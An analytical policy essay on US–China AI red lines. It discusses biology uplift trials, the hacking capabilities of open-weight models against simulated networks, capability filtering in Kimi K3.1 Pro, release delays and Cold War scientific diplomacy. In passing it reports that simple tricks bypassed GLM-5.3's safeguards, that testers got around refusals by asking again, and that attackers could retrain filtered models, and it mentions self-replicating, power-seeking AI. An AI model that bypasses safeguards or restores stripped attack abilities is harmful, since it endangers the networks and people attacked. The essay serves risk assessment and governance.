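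No tester can measure R directly without letting a self-copying program loose on the internet. Uuk and colleagues say more generally that responsible researchers may never be able to get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. Testers would have to estimate R on simulated networks, and the two countries would have to agree on how well defended those networks should be, because many models would look unstoppable against machines without passwords and most would look harmless against a bank's servers. A cautious regulator would test against a realistic mix of the two and keep the weights private once R reached a level well below 1, perhaps 0.5, in case real defenders turned out to be slower than simulated ones.

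## How close are released models to the weapons and cyberattack lines?

The weapons and cyberattack lines need different kinds of evidence. Testers can let a model attack an imitation company network and see how far it gets. They can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work or written questions. By late 2026, open-weight models were very close to the cyberattack line and, if the line is read literally, over it. For biological weapons, the largest laboratory experiment used models that are now more than a year old.

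### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do difficult laboratory work. The participants were 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

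The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Both groups attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the judges didn't know which group had produced each result.

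The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant.

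This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

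That conclusion applies to the models of mid-2025. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5, available for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, available only in the final week. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. So by June 2026 anyone could download a model that was probably better than every model in the trial.

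The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as buying materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. It covered only novices, whereas the Beijing signers wrote about "actors" in general. AI might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

### Why models do better on paper

The same generation of models looked much more dangerous on written tests. Hong and colleagues cite research in which leading models beat experts on questions about biological knowledge, planning experiments and working out why they failed.

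Models also help beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, often approaching or passing experts' scores. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. The paper says "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where AI made no real difference (novices scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it).

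Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why good test answers don't lead to good laboratory work. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect information, and people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

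Practice with the models didn't obviously help, since participants who used them more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Measuring only whether people complete a long procedure can also hide a real improvement in one stage. Suppose a project has a planning stage and a manual stage. AI raises a beginner's chance of getting the plan right from 50% to 90%, a large gain that a written test would show, but the chance of doing the manual work stays at 6%. The chance of completing both rises from 3% to 5.4%. In two groups of 77 people, that is about two successes against four, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

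The participants' progress fits this pattern. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. If later models or better equipment make the manual steps easier, the AI's help with planning could matter much more.

Laboratory trials are too slow for a regulator to rely on instead. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial's last session, and by then developers had released better models.

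Anthropic does not require proof of harm before it acts. For example, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

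These judgements are consistent with the trial. Opus 5.5 is a much newer model, and a company that waits for a conclusive laboratory result before adding protections will add them too late.

Open-weight models don't seem far behind in biology. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's potentially dangerous tasks, and CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. An open-weight model may therefore already be near the level at which Anthropic adds protections, though these results don't show how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

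### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the month of the London meeting, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted because of its cyberattack capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated *exploits* from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw.

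Anthropic concluded that this ability made a general release too dangerous. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The London signers wanted similar restrictions on models with advanced hacking ability. But Anthropic's model was closed, so the company could widen or withdraw access at any time.

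Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but not to think it was harmless, because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with both models.

The head start lasted about five months. By September Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also found to be strong at building exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. All five researchers wrote for a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also singled out GLM-5.3's hacking ability twelve days earlier.

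*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, by Abdullahi, reported in August that Z.ai had delayed publication to finish its safety work. That work evidently didn't make the safeguards hard to bypass.

In June, the security writer Tom Uren had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restricting Mythos was already pointless because open-weight models had closed the gap. He agreed with Western intelligence agencies that organisations should prepare for attackers to have these abilities. He was right that the abilities would spread, but the restriction was still useful because defenders could find thousands of flaws in the five months before they did.

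### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that does about as well as the new open one, then counting the months between their releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index, and its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

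AISI found a slightly smaller gap in July. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience in security. Attacking the network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In December AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new networks with stronger security, and reported the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

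| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of spring 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, from June until the weights came out in November |

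AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed and then stayed about the same. Open-weight models seem to lag more in hacking than they do overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average overall gap since January at four months.

These figures probably understate the abilities of open models slightly, because AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the ones it tested in July. The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, as it sometimes did, the testers asked again.

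A full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro. On average, it reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network.

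That comes close to the wording of the Beijing line, which rules out systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses. A break-in can easily cause losses that are serious for a small company. On a literal reading, an open-weight model had crossed the line by the summer of 2026.

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure a route existed. In a harder test of building exploits for a web browser's software, K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 of them on average. Someone who takes "serious" to mean damage to a large bank could reasonably say that K3 hadn't crossed the line.

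American and British government testers published the result on 23 July, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July. Officials therefore had evidence about a Chinese model's hacking ability before anyone could download it, as a release threshold would require. But there was no agreed score that would have required Moonshot to wait.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot tried to make its next model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Maier's (2026) summary of the company's explanation in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, some of the improvement came from security-related text in *mid-training*, a stage between pre-training and the final training, and some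 from security exercises in the reinforcement learning.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the model with a version trained on all the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working exploit.

| Model | Success rate |
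|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The figure for K3 comes from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so Moonshot still published a model far more dangerous than K3.

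Even the 9.5 points may overstate the protection. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the filtered model's 81% success rate in three attempts would imply about 42% in one, and it would need four or five attempts to match the unfiltered model's 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filtered model may never succeed at some of them, but an attacker who can make one or two more attempts would lose little.

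An attacker could also train the model on the missing material. The same base model can reach at least 90.5%, as the unfiltered version shows, so that is a better estimate of the danger after release than 81%. The extra training would take some money and skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model at about three trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. But one capable group could retrain it and post the result for others.

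Moonshot did more than most developers to explain its decision, and Maier calls its comparison of the two versions rare. As a general rule, the company doesn't want its open weights to extend the overall frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In AISI's December test, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June, which supports that claim.

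The rule is in effect a release threshold that moves. Each time a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot may publish a better one three months later. The public versions of the American models also have safeguards that the testers switched off, yet the rule treats a closed model as though everyone could already use all its abilities. Someone those safeguards would have stopped gains a lot when Moonshot publishes a model of similar ability. Moonshot replies that defenders gain too, including people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review.

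### Filtering as an alternative to withholding

The London signers wanted pre-training data filtering for biology. Moonshot removed hacking material only from the later stages of K3.1 Pro's training, starting with a base model that had already finished pre-training, so the model doesn't test the signers' proposal. A stricter filter on the pre-training data might have had a larger effect.

However, filtering may work poorly for hacking. To repair a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find the mistake and test a solution, and attacking the program takes most of the same steps. K3.1 Pro is excellent at programming. It scored 65.7% on one set of realistic coding tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what makes the model worth using.

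Biology may be different, because some dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts and methods in a fairly small number of specialist papers, and a model can write software or translate letters without them. Filtering made little difference to gpt-oss's biology scores, but the later studies that Tse and colleagues cite are more encouraging. Even without retraining a filtered model, an attacker could connect it to a search engine, and a model with good general ability might understand the missing papers well enough to help.

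To inform a release decision, researchers also need to measure whether a filtered model helps a beginner less with the whole task. A low score on written virology questions would show only that the model had forgotten, or never learned, some facts. In the laboratory trial, both groups could look facts up online, and most people still failed. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would be too small to show whether filtering reduces the help a beginner gets.

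Filtering is therefore worth doing before an open release, since the developer can't add it afterwards and K3.1 Pro kept its programming ability. But in the only large published comparison for hacking, the filtered model still succeeded four times out of five. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50% on Moonshot's test, it would have had to delay both versions.

### How much time could a delay buy?

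Defenders can start preparing when they first get access to a closed model with a new ability. They have until an open-weight model with the same ability becomes public:

**preparation time = lag + delay**

If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI found in July, a three-month delay would give defenders seven to ten months. That would roughly restore the gap AISI measured through most of 2025. The delay would have moved K3.1 Pro's publication from early November 2026 to early February 2027. In those months, the public would have had Kimi K3, which succeeded on 33% of Moonshot's tasks, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro.

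This works only if other developers wait as well. If one of them ignores the rule, the delay stops helping once that developer publishes an equally capable model:

**time gained = the delay, or the wait for an equally capable model from a developer that ignores the rule, whichever is shorter**

In 2026, the wait for a better open-weight model would have been short. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, GLM-5.3 led by September, and K3.1 Pro followed in November, so a new model took the lead about every seven weeks. If Z.ai alone had held back GLM-5.2 for three months, people could have downloaded a better model from Moonshot after about six weeks, and the second half of the delay would have achieved nothing.

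All four of those models came from two Beijing companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. An agreement between them would have covered every model that took the lead in those five months. Other developers, such as DeepSeek, might have caught up during a long delay, so an agreement between two companies wouldn't be enough indefinitely. But a rule wouldn't need hundreds of developers to be useful, at least at first.

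The preparation time is also shorter than it looks, because after defenders find a flaw, someone has to write a repair and users have to install it. Publishing the repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs for a popular web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A delay that ends when repairs are ready, but before users have installed them, could therefore end when attackers would benefit most.

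It would make more sense to set the delay by taking the time defenders need and subtracting the open-weight model's lag behind the closed one. Suppose hospitals and power companies need nine months from the day trusted defenders first get a new closed model. If a comparable open-weight model is ready after four months, its developer should wait five more before releasing it. If it's ready after seven, two more are enough. A fixed three-month delay would leave the hospitals and power companies exposed for two months in the first case and hold the model back a month too long in the second.

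## When have scientists' talks moved rival governments before?

The Beijing red lines statement, published by IDAIS, cites a Cold War precedent in which "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe." Scientists did sometimes influence the American and Soviet governments, but they seem to have succeeded mainly when they could reach a leader who already had reasons to want what they proposed.

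### Pugwash and missile defence

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement, signed by Albert Einstein among others, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how participants talked behind closed doors, then tried to pass ideas quietly to their governments.

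Soviet and Western scientists had very different access to power. The Soviet government chose politically reliable scientists, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. This limited what they could say, but some had direct links to the Kremlin. Western organisers such as Joseph Rotblat could criticise their governments freely, but officials distrusted them. That began to change in the early 1960s. Western governments saw a use for the meetings, and people close to those governments, such as Henry Kissinger, started to attend.

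Historians have studied Pugwash's influence on missile defence most closely. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make war more likely. They expected each country to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have fewer missiles to stop. According to *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989), American scientists made this case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit anti-ballistic missiles.

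The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that Soviet scientists then carried the idea to their leaders and helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The researcher Rani checked this argument step by step in a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum.

There is good evidence that Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

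Hardly any record survives of what the Soviet scientists told their leaders, though they could reach the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, either directly or through respected superiors. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. So the leaders probably knew the argument for limits, but that doesn't show it persuaded them.

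Soviet leaders could also have heard the scientists' argument from American officials during the negotiations. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with the United States, and they may have concluded that missile defences didn't work, so they would lose little by limiting them. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without it. Rani still counts the treaty as a major success for unofficial diplomacy, which seems generous given that uncertainty.

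According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration also had several motives for negotiating the treaty: disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union.

### What historians dispute

The head of the Soviet Pugwash group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, claimed much more. In a 1972 report, he credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the missile defence treaty and the 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground, according to *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023). But he had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to justify continued government support for his group, as Evangelista points out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

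Kraft and Sachse cite one historian who thinks Pugwash produced ideas that shaped the 1963 test ban treaty. They also describe a more direct, unofficial go-between, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from October 1962 to August 1963. Cousins was not a scientist, so his success is weak evidence of what scientists' conferences can achieve.

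Others think that activists and scientists had a negligible influence on the end of the Cold War. Kubbig (1998) calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" but finds limits to what their meetings achieved. Kraft and Sachse doubt that the available evidence can settle the question. Pugwash's leaders avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. It is also unclear what should count as influence. If a physicist mentions an idea over dinner, a colleague repeats it to a minister, and the minister later supports it for other reasons, historians could reasonably disagree about whether the physicist had any influence.

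The Beijing signers therefore draw their comparison more confidently than the evidence allows. Even if Pugwash did bring about the missile defence treaty, Rani thinks the treaty improved relations between the superpowers but had only a small direct effect on the risk of nuclear war.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American officials had long objected to a nuclear test ban on the grounds that they couldn't be sure of detecting secret underground Soviet tests. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed placing seismometers, which measure ground vibrations, near each country's main nuclear test site. The Soviet Academy of Sciences would run the stations jointly with NRDC, which wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification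 Project Status Report* (1986).

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended Soviet nuclear tests the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. A close adviser of his, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Academy, had already been looking for a group to do this kind of monitoring. Velikhov got the government's approval and signed the agreement within a week of Cochran's proposal. Cochran (1987) recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. On 9 July American and Soviet seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan, and by the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

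Velikhov's access mattered because other Soviet leaders disliked the plan. In *An appreciation*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall strong opposition in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. The party gave its formal support on the day the first station went up. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) also ordered an interview with Velikhov in the newspaper *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

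The Soviet government clearly wanted publicity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of the American seismologists had a "strong suspicion" that the government's motives weren't only scientific, but thought the team could still do valuable experiments. The publicity probably helped the project by giving Gorbachev's government a reason to accept foreign scientists near a secret site.

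The Soviet Union limited this openness after it resumed testing in February 1987. A military official came to shut down the stations before each test, and the team had trouble getting back to restart them, so the stations were off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project was meant to show how to detect secret tests, and the shutdowns gave NRDC advance notice of tests that weren't secret.

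The Reagan administration was less cooperative. Unless the Soviet seismologists first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method, it would let them stay for only seven days and would not let them visit the Nevada stations. The Soviet government refused to let them attend. Getting Soviet seismologists to Nevada took two years, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

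The stations also helped with a dispute over the 150-kiloton threshold that the two governments had agreed on for weapons tests. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground. The rock beneath the Kazakh site weakens those waves less than the rock beneath Nevada, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. Cochran said that American officials had corrected too little for this, and that early data from the stations were consistent with Soviet compliance.

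Differences in elicitation could cause the same kind of quarrel over an AI threshold.

The scientists had more success with Congress than with President Reagan. In August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House of Representatives the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. That month the House voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to support a halt, which became law in October 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the law can't be credited to the seismometers alone. The House vote is the most direct evidence of their influence, but the main accounts of that influence come from people who worked on the project.

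Von Hippel and his two colleagues later concluded that demonstrations and visits attract far more attention from governments than papers do. In 1989, American negotiators were saying that nobody could tell a ship's nuclear-armed cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive checks. Velikhov and Cochran borrowed a Soviet warship for a day for a demonstration, and a helicopter carrying a Soviet detector picked up radiation from a nuclear warhead on board at a distance of 70 metres.

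### Keeping AI out of the nuclear decision

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The White House published the wording, and the official Chinese summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The agreement is nonbinding (American Academy of Arts & Sciences, 2026).

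In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published months before the Lima meeting, the American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue reported a shared understanding with their Chinese counterparts that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The two teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight and should comply with the laws of war.

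They had also started a glossary, because they weren't sure they meant the same things by the same words. At their ninth meeting, in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". They compared the definitions their governments had already published, so that each side could see what the other meant, but they didn't try to negotiate shared definitions.

The participants' account is good evidence that the experts agreed before the presidents did, but it doesn't show that either president got the idea from them. It describes the experts' conclusions but mentions no official who received their advice and no government paper that used it. It was also published too early to explain what happened in Lima.

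The idea was also circulating elsewhere. Some Chinese media had reported that Biden and Xi would make a joint declaration on human oversight at their summit in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*. They made no such declaration, but the reports suggest that officials may have been considering one a year before Lima. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes other unofficial US–China meetings, on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, which participants hope will inform decision-makers (NTI, 2026).

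The Brookings–Tsinghua talks probably made the agreement somewhat easier. After several years of discussion, experts on each side could tell their officials that the other side was likely to accept the principle. The participants say they worked discreetly partly to give the two governments confidence to discuss such matters directly. That discretion makes it hard to find out what the talks achieved, as it does for Pugwash.

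The agreement was also easy to make. Neither president had to give up a weapon or let in an inspector, and an outsider has no obvious way to check whether a government is keeping its word. A release threshold would require much more, because a company might have to hold back a valuable product while a foreign competitor decided whether to do the same.

### Which conditions does IDAIS meet?

Four conditions seem to have helped, although only the seismic project clearly met all of them, and then only on the Soviet side.

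| Condition | Pugwash and missile defence | Seismic stations | AI and nuclear weapons | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Good on the Soviet side | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Unclear | Some, mostly in China |
| A narrow question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in Beijing; closer in London |
| A checkable proposal | Not the scientists' main contribution | Yes, and they demonstrated it | No | Not yet |
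| A government already looking for an answer | Yes, Soviet leaders wanted an agreement | Yes in Moscow, no in the White House | Probably | Partly |

IDAIS has some access to officials, mainly Chinese ones, but a day of meetings is much less access than Velikhov had. In his 2023 talk, Evangelista asked, without answering, whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. He also noted that Americans and Chinese have far more contact than Americans and Soviets did, so a meeting of scientists is less special.

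The Chinese and Western scientists in IDAIS already agree on the main dangers, whereas the Americans at Pugwash first had to convince the Soviet scientists, who could then take the argument to their leaders. The IDAIS scientists still have to convince their governments, and the evidence from Pugwash is weakest for that step.

More frequent contact might help with this. Rani concludes that trust and regular meetings were important to Pugwash's success, and the head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind between conferences. The five IDAIS meetings lasted only about 16 days in total over two and a half years, although some of the scientists presumably talk at other times.

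The Beijing signers proposed five red lines and made many other requests, so even an official who liked them all would have had to work out where to begin. Velikhov could ask his government simply to approve three stations in Kazakhstan. The London request to delay models that are very good at hacking is much closer to Velikhov's.

The red line can't be checked yet, because the London signers named no test or score. But they could follow the seismologists' example without waiting for either government. A Chinese and a Western team could run the same hacking test on the same open-weight model and publish their results together. Matching scores would give officials evidence that the two countries could measure the danger in the same way. If the scores differed, the teams could find out why before anyone used such a test to decide whether to release a model's weights.

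The scientists have the least control over whether a government is looking for an answer. Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement, and Gorbachev wanted to show that a test ban could work. American and Chinese officials are now working on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* They evidently want to be able to talk in a crisis, but they may not want to limit which models a company can release.

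## Did the statements change either government's position?

By December 2026 American and Chinese officials were discussing several of the dangers the IDAIS scientists had listed, and they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government seems to have adopted a release threshold. The United States had moved away from the idea, promising in 2024 to help identify thresholds for severe risks but rejecting international control of AI a year later.

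| Date | Official step | Closest it came to a rule on releasing models |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU sign a statement in Seoul | A promise to identify thresholds for severe risks (the US signed, China did not) |
| 9 September 2024 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Warnings about self-replication and power seeking |
| 23 and 26 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan, then China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | None, and both encourage open models |
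| 15 September 2025 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | A scheme for grading risks |
| 24 September 2025 | US speech at the UN Security Council | None |
| 2 June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release |
| 26 September 2026 | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | None, though the US had expected to discuss testing before release |

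### A promise in Seoul

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 ended without a joint statement. The American side said afterwards that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

Eight days later, at a summit in Seoul, ministers promised to identify thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would be severe unless reduced. One of their examples was a model that could replicate "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing signers had written "without explicit human approval and assistance" ten weeks earlier. The United States signed the Seoul statement, but China attended the summit without signing.

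The Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government. In Seoul, it and 15 other developers made a voluntary promise to set their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

The governments were supposed to develop their proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked President Biden's order that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The summit produced no thresholds. China signed the closing declaration, but the United States refused.

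In July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department also advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended watching for evidence of danger. So the American promise in Seoul was about thresholds in general, and the government had not decided that the weights of a model that crossed one should be kept private.

China published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that September, the day after the IDAIS meeting in Venice ended. It includes a warning that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Self-copying and power-seeking resemble two of the five Beijing red lines. But the framework is guidance from a standards committee and doesn't require developers to test for these abilities or withhold a model that has them.

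### Open models and red lines in 2025

The IDAIS scientists asked for verifiable red lines at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. On 23 July, during the meeting, the White House published an AI Action Plan that encouraged American developers to release open-weight models. Three days later, also in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan that supported testing and grading AI risks but also promoted open-source development.

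China's position on open models became a little more cautious that September. The second version of its framework warned that faults in an open model can carry over into products built on it, and that criminals can adapt such a model for crime. It set out a way to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These grades could serve as release thresholds if a high grade required the developer to delay release, but the framework has no such rule. The framework came out seven months before the London statement, so the statement can't have prompted its warning about open models.

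A week later, a much larger group than IDAIS took up the phrase "red lines" at the United Nations. More than 200 public figures, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. One of its organisers was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. Unlike the Beijing statement, the Call set a deadline but left governments to choose the lines.

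Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council two days after the launch that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. That position would rule out the global regulator some signers wanted, but not necessarily a deal between Washington and Beijing. The two governments began negotiating directly the following year.

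### The Beijing summit and the American order

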